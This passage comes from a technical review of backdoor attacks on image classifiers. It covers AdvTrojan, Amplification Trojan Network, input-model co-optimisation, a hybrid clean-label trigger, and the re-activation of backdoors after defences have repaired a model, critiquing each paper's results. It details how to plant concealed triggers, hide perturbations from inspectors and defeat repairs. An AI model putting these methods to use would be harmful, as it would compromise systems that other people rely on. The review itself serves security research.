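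How much the attacker gains therefore depends on how robust a clean model would have been. On MNIST, adversarial training works well, and the trigger turns a model that withstands about nine in ten perturbed images into one that fails on nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, clean models are much weaker, and an attacker with the same perturbation budget could already fool Mądry and colleagues' model more than half the time. An attacker who can try several photographs, or choose a vulnerable one in advance, may not need a backdoor. AdvTrojan would be more useful against a model with stronger defences, provided that the attacker could still plant the backdoor.

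### Choosing the wrong label

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues claim "a success rate close to 100%" against existing defences in most of their experiments. This claim fits the untargeted results, where any misclassification counts as a success. They also tested targeted attacks, taking each of the ten classes in turn as the target and attacking images from the other nine. The table gives the results, with means over the ten target classes.

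| Result of the targeted attack | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class, hardest case | 9.62% | 8.83% | 52.19% |
| Target class, easiest case | 71.79% | 53.76% | 87.01% |
| Target class, mean | 32.3% | 26.2% | 70.4% |
| Correct label, mean | 62.2% | 55.8% | 13.7% |
| Another wrong label, mean | 5.5% | 18.0% | 15.9% |

On MNIST and FMNIST, a targeted attack usually caused no error. The perturbation budget is the same as before, but the task is harder because the perturbation has to reach the region of a particular class, which may be much further away than the nearest point where an untargeted perturbation could cross the decision boundary.

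Some classes are much easier targets than others. On MNIST, the attack turned 71.79% of other digits into an 8 but only 9.62% into a 0. If the FMNIST classes follow the dataset's usual numbering, shirts were the easiest target and trousers the hardest. That would make sense, since shirts look like other classes such as T-shirts, pullovers and coats. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the images in each class and the features the model uses to recognise them.

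An ordinary backdoor is far more reliable for this purpose, and the one that Gu and colleagues planted for MNIST almost never failed. An AdvTrojan attacker can choose a different target label for every image, but the attack usually misses that target on the two greyscale datasets. Liu and colleagues call the targeted success rate high in their conclusion, where they cite the CIFAR-10 minimum of 52.19% but not the much lower minimums for the greyscale datasets.

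They attribute the better CIFAR-10 results to its larger images, and infer that systems with even larger inputs, such as face recognition and autonomous driving, would be more vulnerable still. The inference is weak because the datasets differ in more than size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), about four times as many as an MNIST image, but its perturbation budget is about a tenth as large, so the total change allowed across the image is less than half of MNIST's. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes add up, which implies that the perturbation should have more effect on MNIST if the weights have a similar average size. The CIFAR-10 model may be easier to fool because its classes are harder to separate, and it was the least robust of the three even without a working trigger. Isolating the effect of image size would require running the attack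 on the same pictures at several resolutions.

Liu and colleagues also don't report how often targeted perturbations succeed against the infected models without the trigger, or against vanilla models, so some of the successes in the 70.4% rate on CIFAR-10 might occur without the backdoor. The low rates on MNIST might mean that the infected model copies the vanilla model's weaknesses imperfectly, or that many of these targeted attacks would fail against a vanilla model too.

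### Weaker perturbations and fainter triggers

The main results come from conditions that favour the attacker, who can compute gradients on the infected model, take many steps and use the full budget. Liu and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time, using untargeted attacks.

To imitate an attacker who doesn't have the infected model's weights, they stamped the trigger on each image and ran PGD against a substitute, a separately trained vanilla model. The infected models labelled 10.76% of the resulting images correctly on MNIST, 7.73% on FMNIST and 1.37% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the attack fails more than eight times as often as when the attacker has the weights, but it still succeeds on about 89% of images.

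There was no matching test of transferred perturbations without a working trigger. However, perturbations computed on another model usually reduce accuracy less than ones computed on the model under attack, and even the latter left accuracy on the control images at 90.79%, 69.80% and 39.82%. The trigger therefore probably causes most of the errors on MNIST and FMNIST here too.

The tests ran PGD for 1, 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 steps. With the trigger, accuracy was close to zero in every test with more than one step, but without it, accuracy levelled off and was still well above zero at 1,000 steps. A model can seem robust because the tester stopped PGD too early, but the levelling off makes that explanation unlikely for the infected models. It also means that a user who suspects a backdoor won't expose it just by running PGD for longer.

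Liu and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from zero to the value used in training, in steps of 0.03 on MNIST, 0.02 on FMNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell slowly, hardly at all on MNIST and most noticeably on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on images with the trigger fell much faster, but it approached zero only when the budget was close to the training value. Their description of the attack as effective with small perturbations is fair in the sense that such perturbations cause many errors, but the near-perfect success rates require roughly the full budget.

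They also take the steady decline without the trigger as evidence that the robustness is real. Some defences seem to work only because they make the gradients useless to an attacker, a problem known as obfuscated gradients, and perturbations found in another way still fool these models easily. The steady decline is reassuring, but a stronger check would be to raise the budget well beyond the training value and see whether accuracy falls to zero, as it should if PGD is working properly. The published tests stop at the training value. Still, the infected models were adversarially trained with PGD, so there is no particular reason to doubt that they resist perturbations when the trigger is absent.

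Liu and colleagues compared PGD with the single-step FGSM and with the basic iterative method (BIM), which works like PGD but starts from the image itself instead of a random point near it. With the trigger present, BIM and PGD gave identical accuracy at every budget on every dataset, so the random start made no difference. FGSM was less effective, but it still lowered accuracy considerably as its budget grew. An infected model therefore has no special weakness to PGD when the trigger is present, even though the poisoned training images used only PGD, as one would expect if the model behaves like a vanilla one.

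The MNIST and FMNIST tests used a trigger at 75% of its full brightness, while the poisoned training images carried it at full brightness. The backdoor therefore tolerates some fading. It might tolerate less on CIFAR-10, where the tests used full brightness and the model's features changed sharply only once the trigger reached about 80%. Nobody has published success rates across a range of brightnesses, so it is unclear how far a trigger can fade, for instance through image compression, before the attack fails.

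### Federated learning

Liu and colleagues also simulated federated learning with one attacker and ten honest participants, each of whom trained on a random tenth of the data. The attacker trained an infected model locally and then used model replacement, a known technique, to push the shared model towards it.

They tested two rules for combining the updates. FedAvg takes an average, which an attacker can dominate by making their own update very large. Krum is a defence against this, and selects an update that lies close to many of the others. The two rules gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, the approximate accuracy of the final shared model was:

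| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 65% |
| Trigger only | 65% |
| Perturbation only | over 40% |
| Trigger and perturbation | 12% |

As intended, the trigger and the perturbation together do far more damage to the shared model than either does alone. But the shared model is a much worse classifier than the CIFAR-10 model from ordinary training, which labelled 89.29% of clean images correctly. Without a federated run that has no attacker, it is impossible to tell whether the attack or federated training caused this loss. A drop of that size might also make the other participants suspicious. For MNIST and FMNIST, Liu and colleagues say only that the results support the same conclusion.

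The paper doesn't explain how the attacker's update got past Krum, which should reject an update that differs greatly from the rest. It is also unclear whether the honest participants used adversarial training. If they didn't, the shared model's resistance to perturbations must have come largely from the attacker, and the other participants might wonder why their model was robust.

The attacker was one of only eleven participants, or about 9%. In a federated system that trains across thousands of phones, a single compromised phone would make up a much smaller share, and the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work there.

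### Larger photographs

The only test on larger images used Caltech-101, a dataset of photographs showing about a hundred kinds of object. Its 300-by-200-pixel images each have nearly 60 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. The infected ResNet correctly labelled 40.73% of clean images, 12.30% of perturbed images and none of the images with both the trigger and a perturbation.

Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that AdvTrojan extends to high-resolution images, but it is very weak evidence because the model gets most clean photographs wrong, and few users would deploy such a model. The perturbation alone lowers accuracy from 40.73% to 12.30%, which leaves little for the trigger to remove. The model also largely lacks the "fake robustness" that is supposed to win the user's trust, since it misclassifies almost nine in ten perturbed images that don't contain the trigger.

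The paper attributes the low accuracy to the images' high resolution. Resolution alone is unlikely to be the cause, because other networks routinely classify photographs of this size well. A convincing test would start with a model that is accurate and robust on large images, then show that the trigger removes that robustness.

### Replications and a close relative

No independent group seems to have replicated AdvTrojan, and there seem to be no tests from 2025 or 2026 on larger models or on other kinds of data, such as text or sound. *Trojans and Adversarial Examples: A Lethal Combination*, a submission to the 2021 ICLR machine-learning conference, is an earlier version of the same paper, so it doesn't count as separate evidence. Some later work recognises this type of attack but doesn't test it. For example, *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things* (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues,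 2023) lists combined attacks as one of eight categories of attack on machine learning.

The closest independent work takes a different route to a similar result. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Amplification Trojan Network*, leave the classifier's weights alone and put a small extra network in front of it. This network, called ATNet, alters each image before the classifier receives it, and the attacker can switch it on or off. If $F$ is the classifier, $G$ is ATNet and $\delta$ is a small perturbation, the attack requires:

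| ATNet | Clean image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Off | $F(x)$ is correct | $F(x+\delta)$ is correct |
| On | $F(G(x))$ is correct | $F(G(x+\delta))$ is wrong |

These four cases are almost the same as AdvTrojan's, with the switch in place of the trigger. The perturbation is harmless when ATNet is off and causes an error when ATNet is on.

Hu and colleagues borrowed ATNet's design from a network that other researchers had built to remove adversarial perturbations, and trained it to amplify them instead. The training alternates between two steps. The first holds ATNet fixed and computes a perturbation that pushes the combined system towards a chosen wrong label $y_t$. The second holds the perturbation fixed and adjusts ATNet to minimise

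$$c\,\big\|F(G(x)) - F(x)\big\|^2 + L\big(F(G(x+\delta)),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the output is from the wrong label. The first term, weighted by $c$, keeps the classifier's scores for clean images close to their values without ATNet. The second term makes the perturbed image more likely to receive the wrong label, without any change to the classifier itself.

An ordinary perturbation might fool the classifier even with ATNet switched off, which would reveal the attack to an inspector. Hu and colleagues therefore modified FGSM to avoid this. They compute the gradient $g_b$ of the attack's loss with ATNet on, and the gradient $g_h$ of the classifier's ordinary loss with ATNet off. They then subtract the part of $g_b$ that is parallel to $g_h$:

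$$\delta = -\varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(g_b - \frac{g_b \cdot g_h}{\|g_h\|^2}\, g_h\right)$$

The remaining direction is perpendicular to $g_h$, so a small step along it barely changes the classifier's own loss. Taking the sign of each value changes the direction somewhat, so the concealment is only approximate. A multi-step version also adds a penalty whenever the perturbation changes the classifier's output with ATNet off.

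The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small part of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The ImageNet attack needed only five training images per category. The CIFAR-10 target was a ResNet-18 with 95.00% accuracy on clean images. Hu and colleagues report that the attack also succeeded against adversarially trained classifiers.

This supports the idea that a hidden component can make a classifier far more sensitive to perturbations without reducing its accuracy on clean inputs. It doesn't confirm that poisoned training can put both behaviours into one set of weights, which is AdvTrojan's distinctive claim.

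Someone who plants ATNet needs to tamper with the software around the classifier or with a camera's image processor, and needs a way to operate the switch, whereas an AdvTrojan attacker can activate the backdoor through the image alone. But an investigator who keeps a copy of an AdvTrojan image can reproduce the error by running it through the infected model again, while an ATNet image will usually receive the correct label once the attacker has switched ATNet off.

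## Optimising the input and the model together

An AdvTrojan attacker trains the model first and computes the perturbation afterwards. In input-model co-optimisation (IMC), the attacker alternates between adjusting the image and adjusting the model, so that each needs to change less. Pang and colleagues developed this framework to study how the two changes interact, and found that a small amount of one can replace a large amount of the other.

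### Three aims in conflict

Pang and colleagues give the attacker three aims:

- **Efficacy.** The model assigns the perturbed image to the target class.
- **Fidelity.** The perturbed image still looks like the original. Any change to it adds to the fidelity loss, $\ell_f(x)$.
- **Specificity.** The model treats all other images as before. Any change in their labels adds to the specificity loss, $\ell_s(\theta)$.

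An attacker cannot achieve perfect efficacy, fidelity and specificity together, because an unchanged model gives an unchanged image the same label as before. But an attacker who needs a certain efficacy can still choose how much fidelity and how much specificity to give up for it.

Let $T$ be the set of images that the attacker wants the model to mislabel, each with its own target class $y_t$. With a limit $\varepsilon$ on the fidelity loss and a limit $\sigma$ on the specificity loss, the objective is

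$$\min_{\theta:\; \ell_s(\theta) \le \sigma} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \in T} \Big[ \min_{x:\; \ell_f(x) \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x, y_t) \Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is an original image and $x$ its perturbed version. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, where the inner optimisation finds a perturbation that raises the loss and the outer one trains the weights to lower it. In IMC, both optimisations lower the loss, because one attacker controls both the perturbation and the weights.

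Simpler attacks are special cases of this objective:

| Attack | Change to the image | Change to the model | Images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | up to $\varepsilon$ | none ($\sigma = 0$) | one |
| Pure poisoning | none ($\varepsilon = 0$) | up to $\sigma$ | one or more |
| Ordinary backdoor | the same trigger on every image | up to $\sigma$ | any image, with one target class |

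In pure poisoning, the attacker retrains the model to mislabel particular images exactly as they are.

### Taking turns

The image and the weights depend on each other, which makes the objective hard to solve directly. Pang and colleagues replaced the two limits with penalties,

$$\min_{x,\,\theta} \; L(\theta, x, y_t) + \lambda\, \ell_f(x) + \nu\, \ell_s(\theta)$$

where a larger $\lambda$ protects the image and a larger $\nu$ protects the model's other predictions. Their algorithm starts from a clean image and a clean model, then repeats two steps:

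1. Hold the weights fixed and move the image towards the target class with PGD, staying within the perturbation budget.
2. Hold the image fixed and retrain the model on its original training data mixed with copies of the perturbed image, which carry the target label.

Including the original data in step 2 keeps the specificity loss down, since the model must still classify those images correctly. The process usually converged in fewer than 20 rounds.

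Pang and colleagues used Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined by an inner optimisation, to show that when the image and the model are optimised in turn, retraining need not undo the benefit of the last perturbation. If $x$ is the best perturbed image for the current weights, then a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on $x$ most steeply also lowers the joint loss. For a neural network, PGD finds only an approximately best image, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

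### Trading fidelity for specificity

To measure the trade-off, Pang and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test images from each of four datasets, with a random target class for each image. They measured specificity loss as the share of the remaining test images whose labels changed, and fidelity loss as the largest change to any pixel.

| Dataset | Content | Clean model's accuracy | Accuracy lost to pure poisoning |
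|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 95.23% | 0.12% |
| Mini-ImageNet | larger photographs, 20 classes | 94.56% | 3.83% |
| ISIC | skin lesions, 7 diagnoses | 88.18% | 1.62% |
| GTSRB | road signs, 43 classes | 99.12% | 0.27% |

The network was a ResNet-101 for ISIC and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. The last column applies when the attacker requires at least 90% confidence in the target class.

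Pang and colleagues then divided each loss by the loss the corresponding single attack incurs to reach the same confidence. A fidelity loss of 1 therefore means that the combined attack perturbs the input as much as a purely adversarial attack, and a specificity loss of 1 means that it damages other predictions as much as pure poisoning does.

They found that a small increase in one loss produced a much larger decrease in the other, which they call the leverage effect. On GTSRB, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.05 cut the specificity loss by more than 0.48. Conversely, accepting a specificity loss of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 reduced the fidelity loss by 0.37. The effect was stronger when the attacker demanded higher confidence, and strongest on GTSRB, perhaps because that model was the most accurate and had the most classes.

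Some of these ratios correspond to very small differences in accuracy. Pure poisoning lowers the GTSRB model's accuracy by 0.27 percentage points, so reducing that loss by 48% makes a difference of about 0.13 points, which few users would notice. On CIFAR-10, pure poisoning reduces the number of correctly classified images by about 11 out of the 9,000 used to measure accuracy. The leverage effect matters more on Mini-ImageNet, where a user might well notice a loss of 3.83 points.

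The perturbation in the GTSRB example may also be too small to store in an image file. The default budget was 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. If the purely adversarial attack used all of it, a perturbation 5% as large would be 0.4. An 8-bit image file stores only whole numbers, so rounding could remove the perturbation unless the attacker can pass unrounded values to the model.

### When two weak attacks combine

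Pang and colleagues also fixed the fidelity and specificity losses and measured the average confidence in the target class. On ISIC, the adversarial attack alone reached a confidence of about 0.25 with a fidelity loss of 0.2, and poisoning alone reached about 0.4 with a specificity loss of 0.2. With both losses at 0.2, IMC reached more than 0.8. They call this the amplification effect. On every dataset, IMC could reach a confidence of 1 with suitable settings, while neither single attack reached 0.9 even with its own loss at 1.

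The joint attack uses two budgets where each single attack uses one, so it should do better. Pang and colleagues make the stronger claim that IMC beats a simple combination of the two attacks. Exceeding the sum of the single attacks' confidences (0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65) doesn't establish this, because confidences don't add. A classifier computes them from scores, and adding a fixed amount to a class's score multiplies its odds.

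For example, suppose that the clean model gives the target class a confidence of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Raising this to 25% multiplies the odds by 6.3, and raising it to 40% multiplies them by 12.7. If the perturbation and the poisoning act independently on the score, together they produce odds of

$$\tfrac{1}{19} \times 6.3 \times 12.7 \approx 4.2$$

which is a confidence of about 81%. A starting confidence of 1% would give about 96%. The published figures are averages over many images, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that two attacks could produce the ISIC result without strengthening each other at all. A better test would poison a model without considering the perturbation, run PGD against it afterwards, and compare the result with IMC at the same two losses. Pang and colleagues don't report one.

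The attacker benefits either way, because two changes that are each too weak to flip the label can flip it together.

### The spherical-cap model

Pang and colleagues explain the leverage effect with a geometric model in which the original image lies at distance $h$ from a flat decision boundary between two classes. An adversarial attack moves the image the distance $h$ to the boundary. A poisoning attack leaves the image in place and makes the boundary bulge out until it reaches the image. Pang and colleagues model the bulge as a spherical cap of height $h$, which is the piece that a flat cut removes from a ball. The ball's radius $r$ is the smallest that the network can produce, since a network of limited complexity cannot bend its boundary arbitrarily sharply.

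Every input inside the cap changes label. If inputs are spread evenly there, the specificity loss is proportional to the cap's volume. In $d$ dimensions, the slice at depth $s$ below the tip is a ball of radius $\sqrt{2rs - s^2}$ in $d-1$ dimensions, so adding up the slices gives

$$V(h) \;\propto\; \int_0^h (2rs - s^2)^{(d-1)/2} \, ds$$

An IMC attacker moves the image by a fraction $z$ of the distance, and the bulge only has to cover the rest. The leverage is the share of specificity loss saved, divided by the share of fidelity loss spent:

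$$\phi(z) = \frac{1 - V\big((1-z)h\big)/V(h)}{z}$$

Pang and colleagues proved that $\phi(z)$ is greater than 1 for every $z$ between 0 and 1. This is because the cap's slices get wider from tip to base. Reducing the cap's height by a tenth removes the same volume as cutting off the widest tenth, at the base, so the cap loses more than a tenth of its volume. The proof assumes that the cap is shallower than a hemisphere, because beyond that point the slices get narrower again.

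In many dimensions almost all of the volume is near the base. When the cap is shallow, $s^2$ is negligible beside $2rs$, and the integral is proportional to $h^{(d+1)/2}$. With $d = 50$, the value that Pang and colleagues use to illustrate the effect, the exponent is 25.5. A perturbation that covers 10% of the distance leaves $0.9^{25.5}$, or about 7%, of the volume:

| Share of the distance covered by the perturbation | Specificity loss that remains | Leverage |
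|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 14.6 |
| 10% | 7% | 9.3 |
| 20% | 0.3% | 5.0 |

The leverage falls as the perturbation grows because there is less specificity loss left to reduce. The model also explains amplification. If a perturbation moves the input most of the way to the decision boundary without flipping the label, a small bulge in the boundary is enough to flip it.

### How well the model fits

The model correctly predicts a disproportionate trade-off, but the effect it predicts is much too large. With $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation covering 5% of the distance would avoid more than 99% of the specificity loss, even for a cap as deep as a hemisphere. To reproduce the measured results, the shallow-cap formula needs a $d$ of about 25 for GTSRB and about 4 for CIFAR-10. The gap between these values suggests that a cap is a poor description of what retraining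 does, although their small size may mean that only a few directions matter near a given image.

Pang and colleagues assume a flat boundary "for simplicity". Their result also depends on the boundary moving only near the image. If retraining instead shifted a whole section of the boundary sideways, the affected volume would grow in proportion to the distance, and the leverage would be exactly 1. Retraining changes weights that the network uses for every image, so some of its effects are probably spread out in this way.

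The assumption of even density is also doubtful, because most points in a high-dimensional cap look like noise, while the experiments measured errors on real photographs. A bulge just large enough to reach one photograph may contain no others. If so, any other photographs whose labels changed in the experiments must lie outside the bulge.

Without the limit on curvature, the attacker would gain nothing from perturbing the image. The network could form an arbitrarily thin spike that reaches the image, so poisoning alone could change its label with almost no effect on other inputs. Pure poisoning has little effect on other inputs on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which suggests that real networks can come fairly close to this.

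### What basic IMC requires

The basic algorithm retrains the model around one image, so the attacker must know in advance which image they will submit. This is plausible for someone who uploads their own file, such as a medical scan, but much less plausible for an attack on a car's camera. The attacker also chooses the target class before training, whereas an AdvTrojan attacker can wait until the model is in use to choose both the image and the target class.

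IMC and AdvTrojan also weaken the model in different ways. IMC moves the decision boundary closer to the chosen image, so anyone who perturbs that image in the right direction can change its label more easily. With AdvTrojan, the weakness appears only when the input contains the trigger.

### Optimising a reusable trigger

An attacker who wants to target any image can use IMC to optimise a shared trigger instead. Pang and colleagues demonstrated this by improving TrojanNN, an earlier backdoor attack. In TrojanNN, the attacker chooses the trigger's shape and position, such as a square in a corner, then adjusts its pixel values until it strongly activates a few neurons that clean images rarely activate. The attacker then retrains the model to associate the trigger with the target class.

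The weakness of TrojanNN is that it optimises the trigger only once, before retraining. Retraining changes the network, and the trigger may then no longer activate the neurons that the attacker designed it for. Pang and colleagues' version, TrojanNN*, starts from the TrojanNN trigger and alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model. It blends the trigger $t$ into each image using a mask $m$:

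$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask is 0 where there is no trigger, and elsewhere it gives the trigger's opacity, so a trigger that is 70% transparent has a mask value of 0.3. The fidelity loss is the sum of the mask values, so it falls if the trigger becomes smaller or fainter. The attacker can choose which of these to optimise, and can also add a detector's score to the objective.

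The comparison counted an attack as successful only if the model assigned the target class more than 95% confidence. On GTSRB, with a trigger 0.4 times as wide as the image and 70% transparent, TrojanNN* had a success rate 0.39 higher than TrojanNN. On CIFAR-10, with a width of 0.3 and 20% transparency, the difference was 0.36. Pang and colleagues picked these examples from a range of settings, though TrojanNN* was better on all four datasets. Triggers this wide are easy to see unless they are very faint.

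### Is joint optimisation necessary?

A later benchmark, *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), tested IMC alongside seven other backdoor attacks, training ten models for each attack and setting. All the attacks ran under the same conditions, but four of the researchers had also worked on IMC, so this is not an independent replication. The table shows some of the success rates. A "faint" trigger is 80% transparent, and the ImageNet test used only ten classes.

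| Attack | CIFAR-10, faint 3×3 trigger | ImageNet, opaque 3×3 trigger | ImageNet, faint 7×7 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 90.0% | 11.4% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 95.2% | 11.6% |
| Latent backdoor | 100.0% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

The latent backdoor trains the model to give triggered images the same internal features as the target class. It did as well as IMC on CIFAR-10 without optimising the trigger's pattern. With an opaque trigger on ImageNet, even BadNets succeeded 90% of the time. IMC had a large advantage in the last column, where the other attacks did little better than the 10% expected by chance.

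The attacks differ in more than their use of joint optimisation, so the benchmark also compared three versions of BadNets to test whether joint optimisation causes that advantage. One had a fixed trigger, one optimised the trigger before training the model, and one optimised the trigger and model together. With a 90% transparent trigger, joint optimisation raised the success rate by over 60% compared with the fixed trigger, which is the best evidence that joint optimisation itself helps.

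Easier methods may give a similar benefit on small images. When the nine pixels of the faint CIFAR-10 trigger were placed randomly instead of in a square, the BadNets success rate rose from 72.4% to 97.6%, while IMC's fell from 100% to 94.5%.

Joint optimisation also affects how well a backdoor survives when a user adapts the model. When the user retrained every layer on the same dataset, IMC still succeeded 88.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for TrojanNN and 30.4% for BadNets. But when the user adapted an ImageNet model to CIFAR-10, IMC succeeded only 14.3% of the time, while BadNets succeeded 77.0% of the time. Pang and colleagues suggest that closely tuning the trigger and model to each other makes them overfit the original data. An attacker who doesn't know what the victim will use the model for might therefore do better with a cruder backdoor.

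### Combining a fixed pattern with a per-image one

*Mask-Guided Hybrid Triggers for Robust Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2026) introduces the Mask-Guided Hybrid Trigger (MGHT), which uses joint optimisation when the attacker can only poison data. The paper is by Pang, Ji and colleagues at Shanghai University, a different group from the Pang and Ji behind IMC. They took their alternating training from COMBAT, a 2024 attack, and don't cite IMC.

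MGHT keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images, like the label-consistent attack described earlier, so it also has to stop the model from ignoring the trigger. A fixed pattern is easy for the model to learn but also easier to detect. A pattern that varies from image to image is harder to detect but also harder to learn. MGHT combines a fixed pattern $t$ with a per-image pattern that a neural network $g$ generates:

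$$x' = x + (1 - M) \odot t + M \odot g\big(x + (1 - M) \odot t\big)$$

A second network produces the mask $M$, whose values between 0 and 1 determine which pattern dominates at each pixel. The generator $g$ receives the image with the fixed pattern already added, so it can adapt to that pattern. Neither pattern changes a pixel by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

The attacker cannot see the victim's model, so they train a substitute on the poisoned data. They alternately update the substitute and the trigger, which includes the fixed pattern and both networks. A "synergy loss" penalises the trigger unless the two patterns together push the substitute towards the target class more strongly than either does alone. Another term penalises the trigger if a clean model misclassifies the triggered images. The trigger therefore shouldn't work as an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and the attack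 depends on the backdoor.

The results allow a rough estimate of what each part contributes. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces, and ImageNet-10 is another ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns trained separately and mixed equally | 85.73% | 69.78% | 98.51% |
| Mask and joint training, no synergy loss | 98.26% | 76.89% | 99.97% |
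| Full MGHT | 99.69% | 87.78% | 99.97% |

Pang and colleagues credit the improvement over the simple mixture mainly to the mask. That fits their CIFAR-10 results, where most of the gain comes before they add the synergy loss. On ImageNet-10, however, the synergy loss adds about 11 points, while the mask and joint training together add only about 7. The synergy loss also lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet-10 images from 93% to 91%. Pang and colleagues don't report how well each pattern works alone in a victim's model, so it is unclear how much the attack needs both.

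Another attack, which uses image style as its trigger, had a higher success rate than MGHT on ImageNet-10, at 98.89%, but its model labelled only 86% of clean images correctly. MGHT also needs a lot of poisoned data. On CIFAR-10 the attacker altered 4% of the training set, or 2,000 images, which is about 40% of the target class. However, the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture. When the substitute model and the victim's model had different architectures, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was at least 92.99%.

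## Reviving a backdoor after it has been removed

AdvTrojan and IMC attackers plan for the perturbation when they train the model. A re-activation attack can instead start from an ordinary backdoor, with the attacker adding a perturbation to the trigger only after a defender has repaired the model. Perturbations can also make a clean model predict a chosen class, so a successful attack doesn't by itself show that any of the backdoor survived the repair.

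### How defenders remove a backdoor

Someone who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor usually has some clean images, but too few to train a replacement. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on those images. They don't reinforce the response to the trigger, so it tends to fade. Stronger versions of fine-tuning change the weights more. FST resets the final layer before retraining it, FT-SAM trains the model toward weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the model to match the internal activity of a cleaner "teacher" network.

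Pruning removes parts of the network instead. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2025) describes the usual method for convolutional networks, which multiplies each channel's output by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 switches the channel off. The method assumes that the backdoor depends on particular channels that the model can do without.

In unlearning, the defender makes a substitute for the unknown trigger, adds it to clean images and trains the model to label them correctly. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) classifies Neural Cleanse (NC), i-BAU and SAU as unlearning methods. NC reconstructs a trigger pattern, while i-BAU and SAU use adversarial perturbations as substitutes.

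Researchers usually judge a repair by the model's accuracy on clean images and the success rate of the original trigger. A repaired model with high accuracy and a low success rate looks the same as a clean model on these measures. But the success rate depends only on the final labels. Suppose that, before the repair, the target class scored 8 points above the correct class on a triggered image. The attack now fails whether the target class scores 0.5 points below the correct class or 8 points below, but a small perturbation could close the 0.5-point gap much more easily.

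### Measuring what remains

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for remnants inside repaired models. They first found the neurons in each layer of the backdoored model that respond most to the trigger. They then recorded the activity of the same neurons on triggered images in the backdoored model, the repaired model and a clean model. A standard measure called centred kernel alignment gives the similarity $S_l$ between two models' activity in layer $l$, with 1 for identical activity. The backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) averages this over $N$ layers:

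$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_l(\text{repaired, backdoored}) - S_l(\text{clean, backdoored})}{1 - S_l(\text{clean, backdoored})}$$

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0. Repaired models kept high scores even when the trigger's success rate had fallen almost to zero. Models repaired with FST scored especially high, which makes sense because resetting the final layer can cut the link between the trigger and the target class while earlier layers still respond to the trigger. Those repaired with SAU, FT-SAM or i-BAU scored lower. For most of the backdoors, re-activation was easier in models with higher scores.

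The coefficient may partly measure similarity due to shared starting weights. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, while a separately trained clean model doesn't, so the repaired and backdoored models would probably have similar activity even in neurons unrelated to the backdoor. Running the same comparison on those neurons would show how much of the coefficient comes from the backdoor.

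### Adding a perturbation to the trigger

The attack looks for one perturbation $\Delta$ that works on all triggered images. With $\theta_R$ for the repaired model's weights, the main part of the objective is

$$\min_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_i L(\theta_R,\, x_i + t + \Delta,\, y_t)$$

A second term reduces the probability of the strongest competing class. Zhu and colleagues tested three levels of access. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the weights and uses PGD. In the query-based setting, the attacker can only submit images and read the class scores, so they search for a perturbation by trial and error. In the transfer setting, the attacker repairs their own copies of the backdoored model and computes a perturbation that works on several of them, hoping it will also work on the victim's.

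The main tests used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with seven backdoors and six repairs. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defender had clean images equal to 5% of it. The perturbation budget was 0.05 for pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale. Before any repair, the triggers succeeded 98.26% of the time on average. Afterwards, the average success rates were:

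| Repair | Original trigger | White-box re-activation | Query-based re-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| i-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

The NC average combines two very different outcomes. NC had no effect on four of the backdoors, so there was nothing to revive. It cut the other three to below 3%, and the white-box attack brought each back to at least 92%.

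The query-based attack was less reliable and sometimes weakened the trigger. The Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a second image mixed faintly into the input, still worked 47.64% of the time after NAD, but only 14.14% of the time once the perturbation was added, presumably because the search had converged on a poor perturbation.

Average transfer success ranged from 70.33% against FST to 99.51% against NAD. These tests limited the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the others. For all seven backdoors, the published transfer results for FT-SAM are identical to the white-box results for i-BAU. This is probably a copying error, so the FT-SAM transfer results are best ignored.

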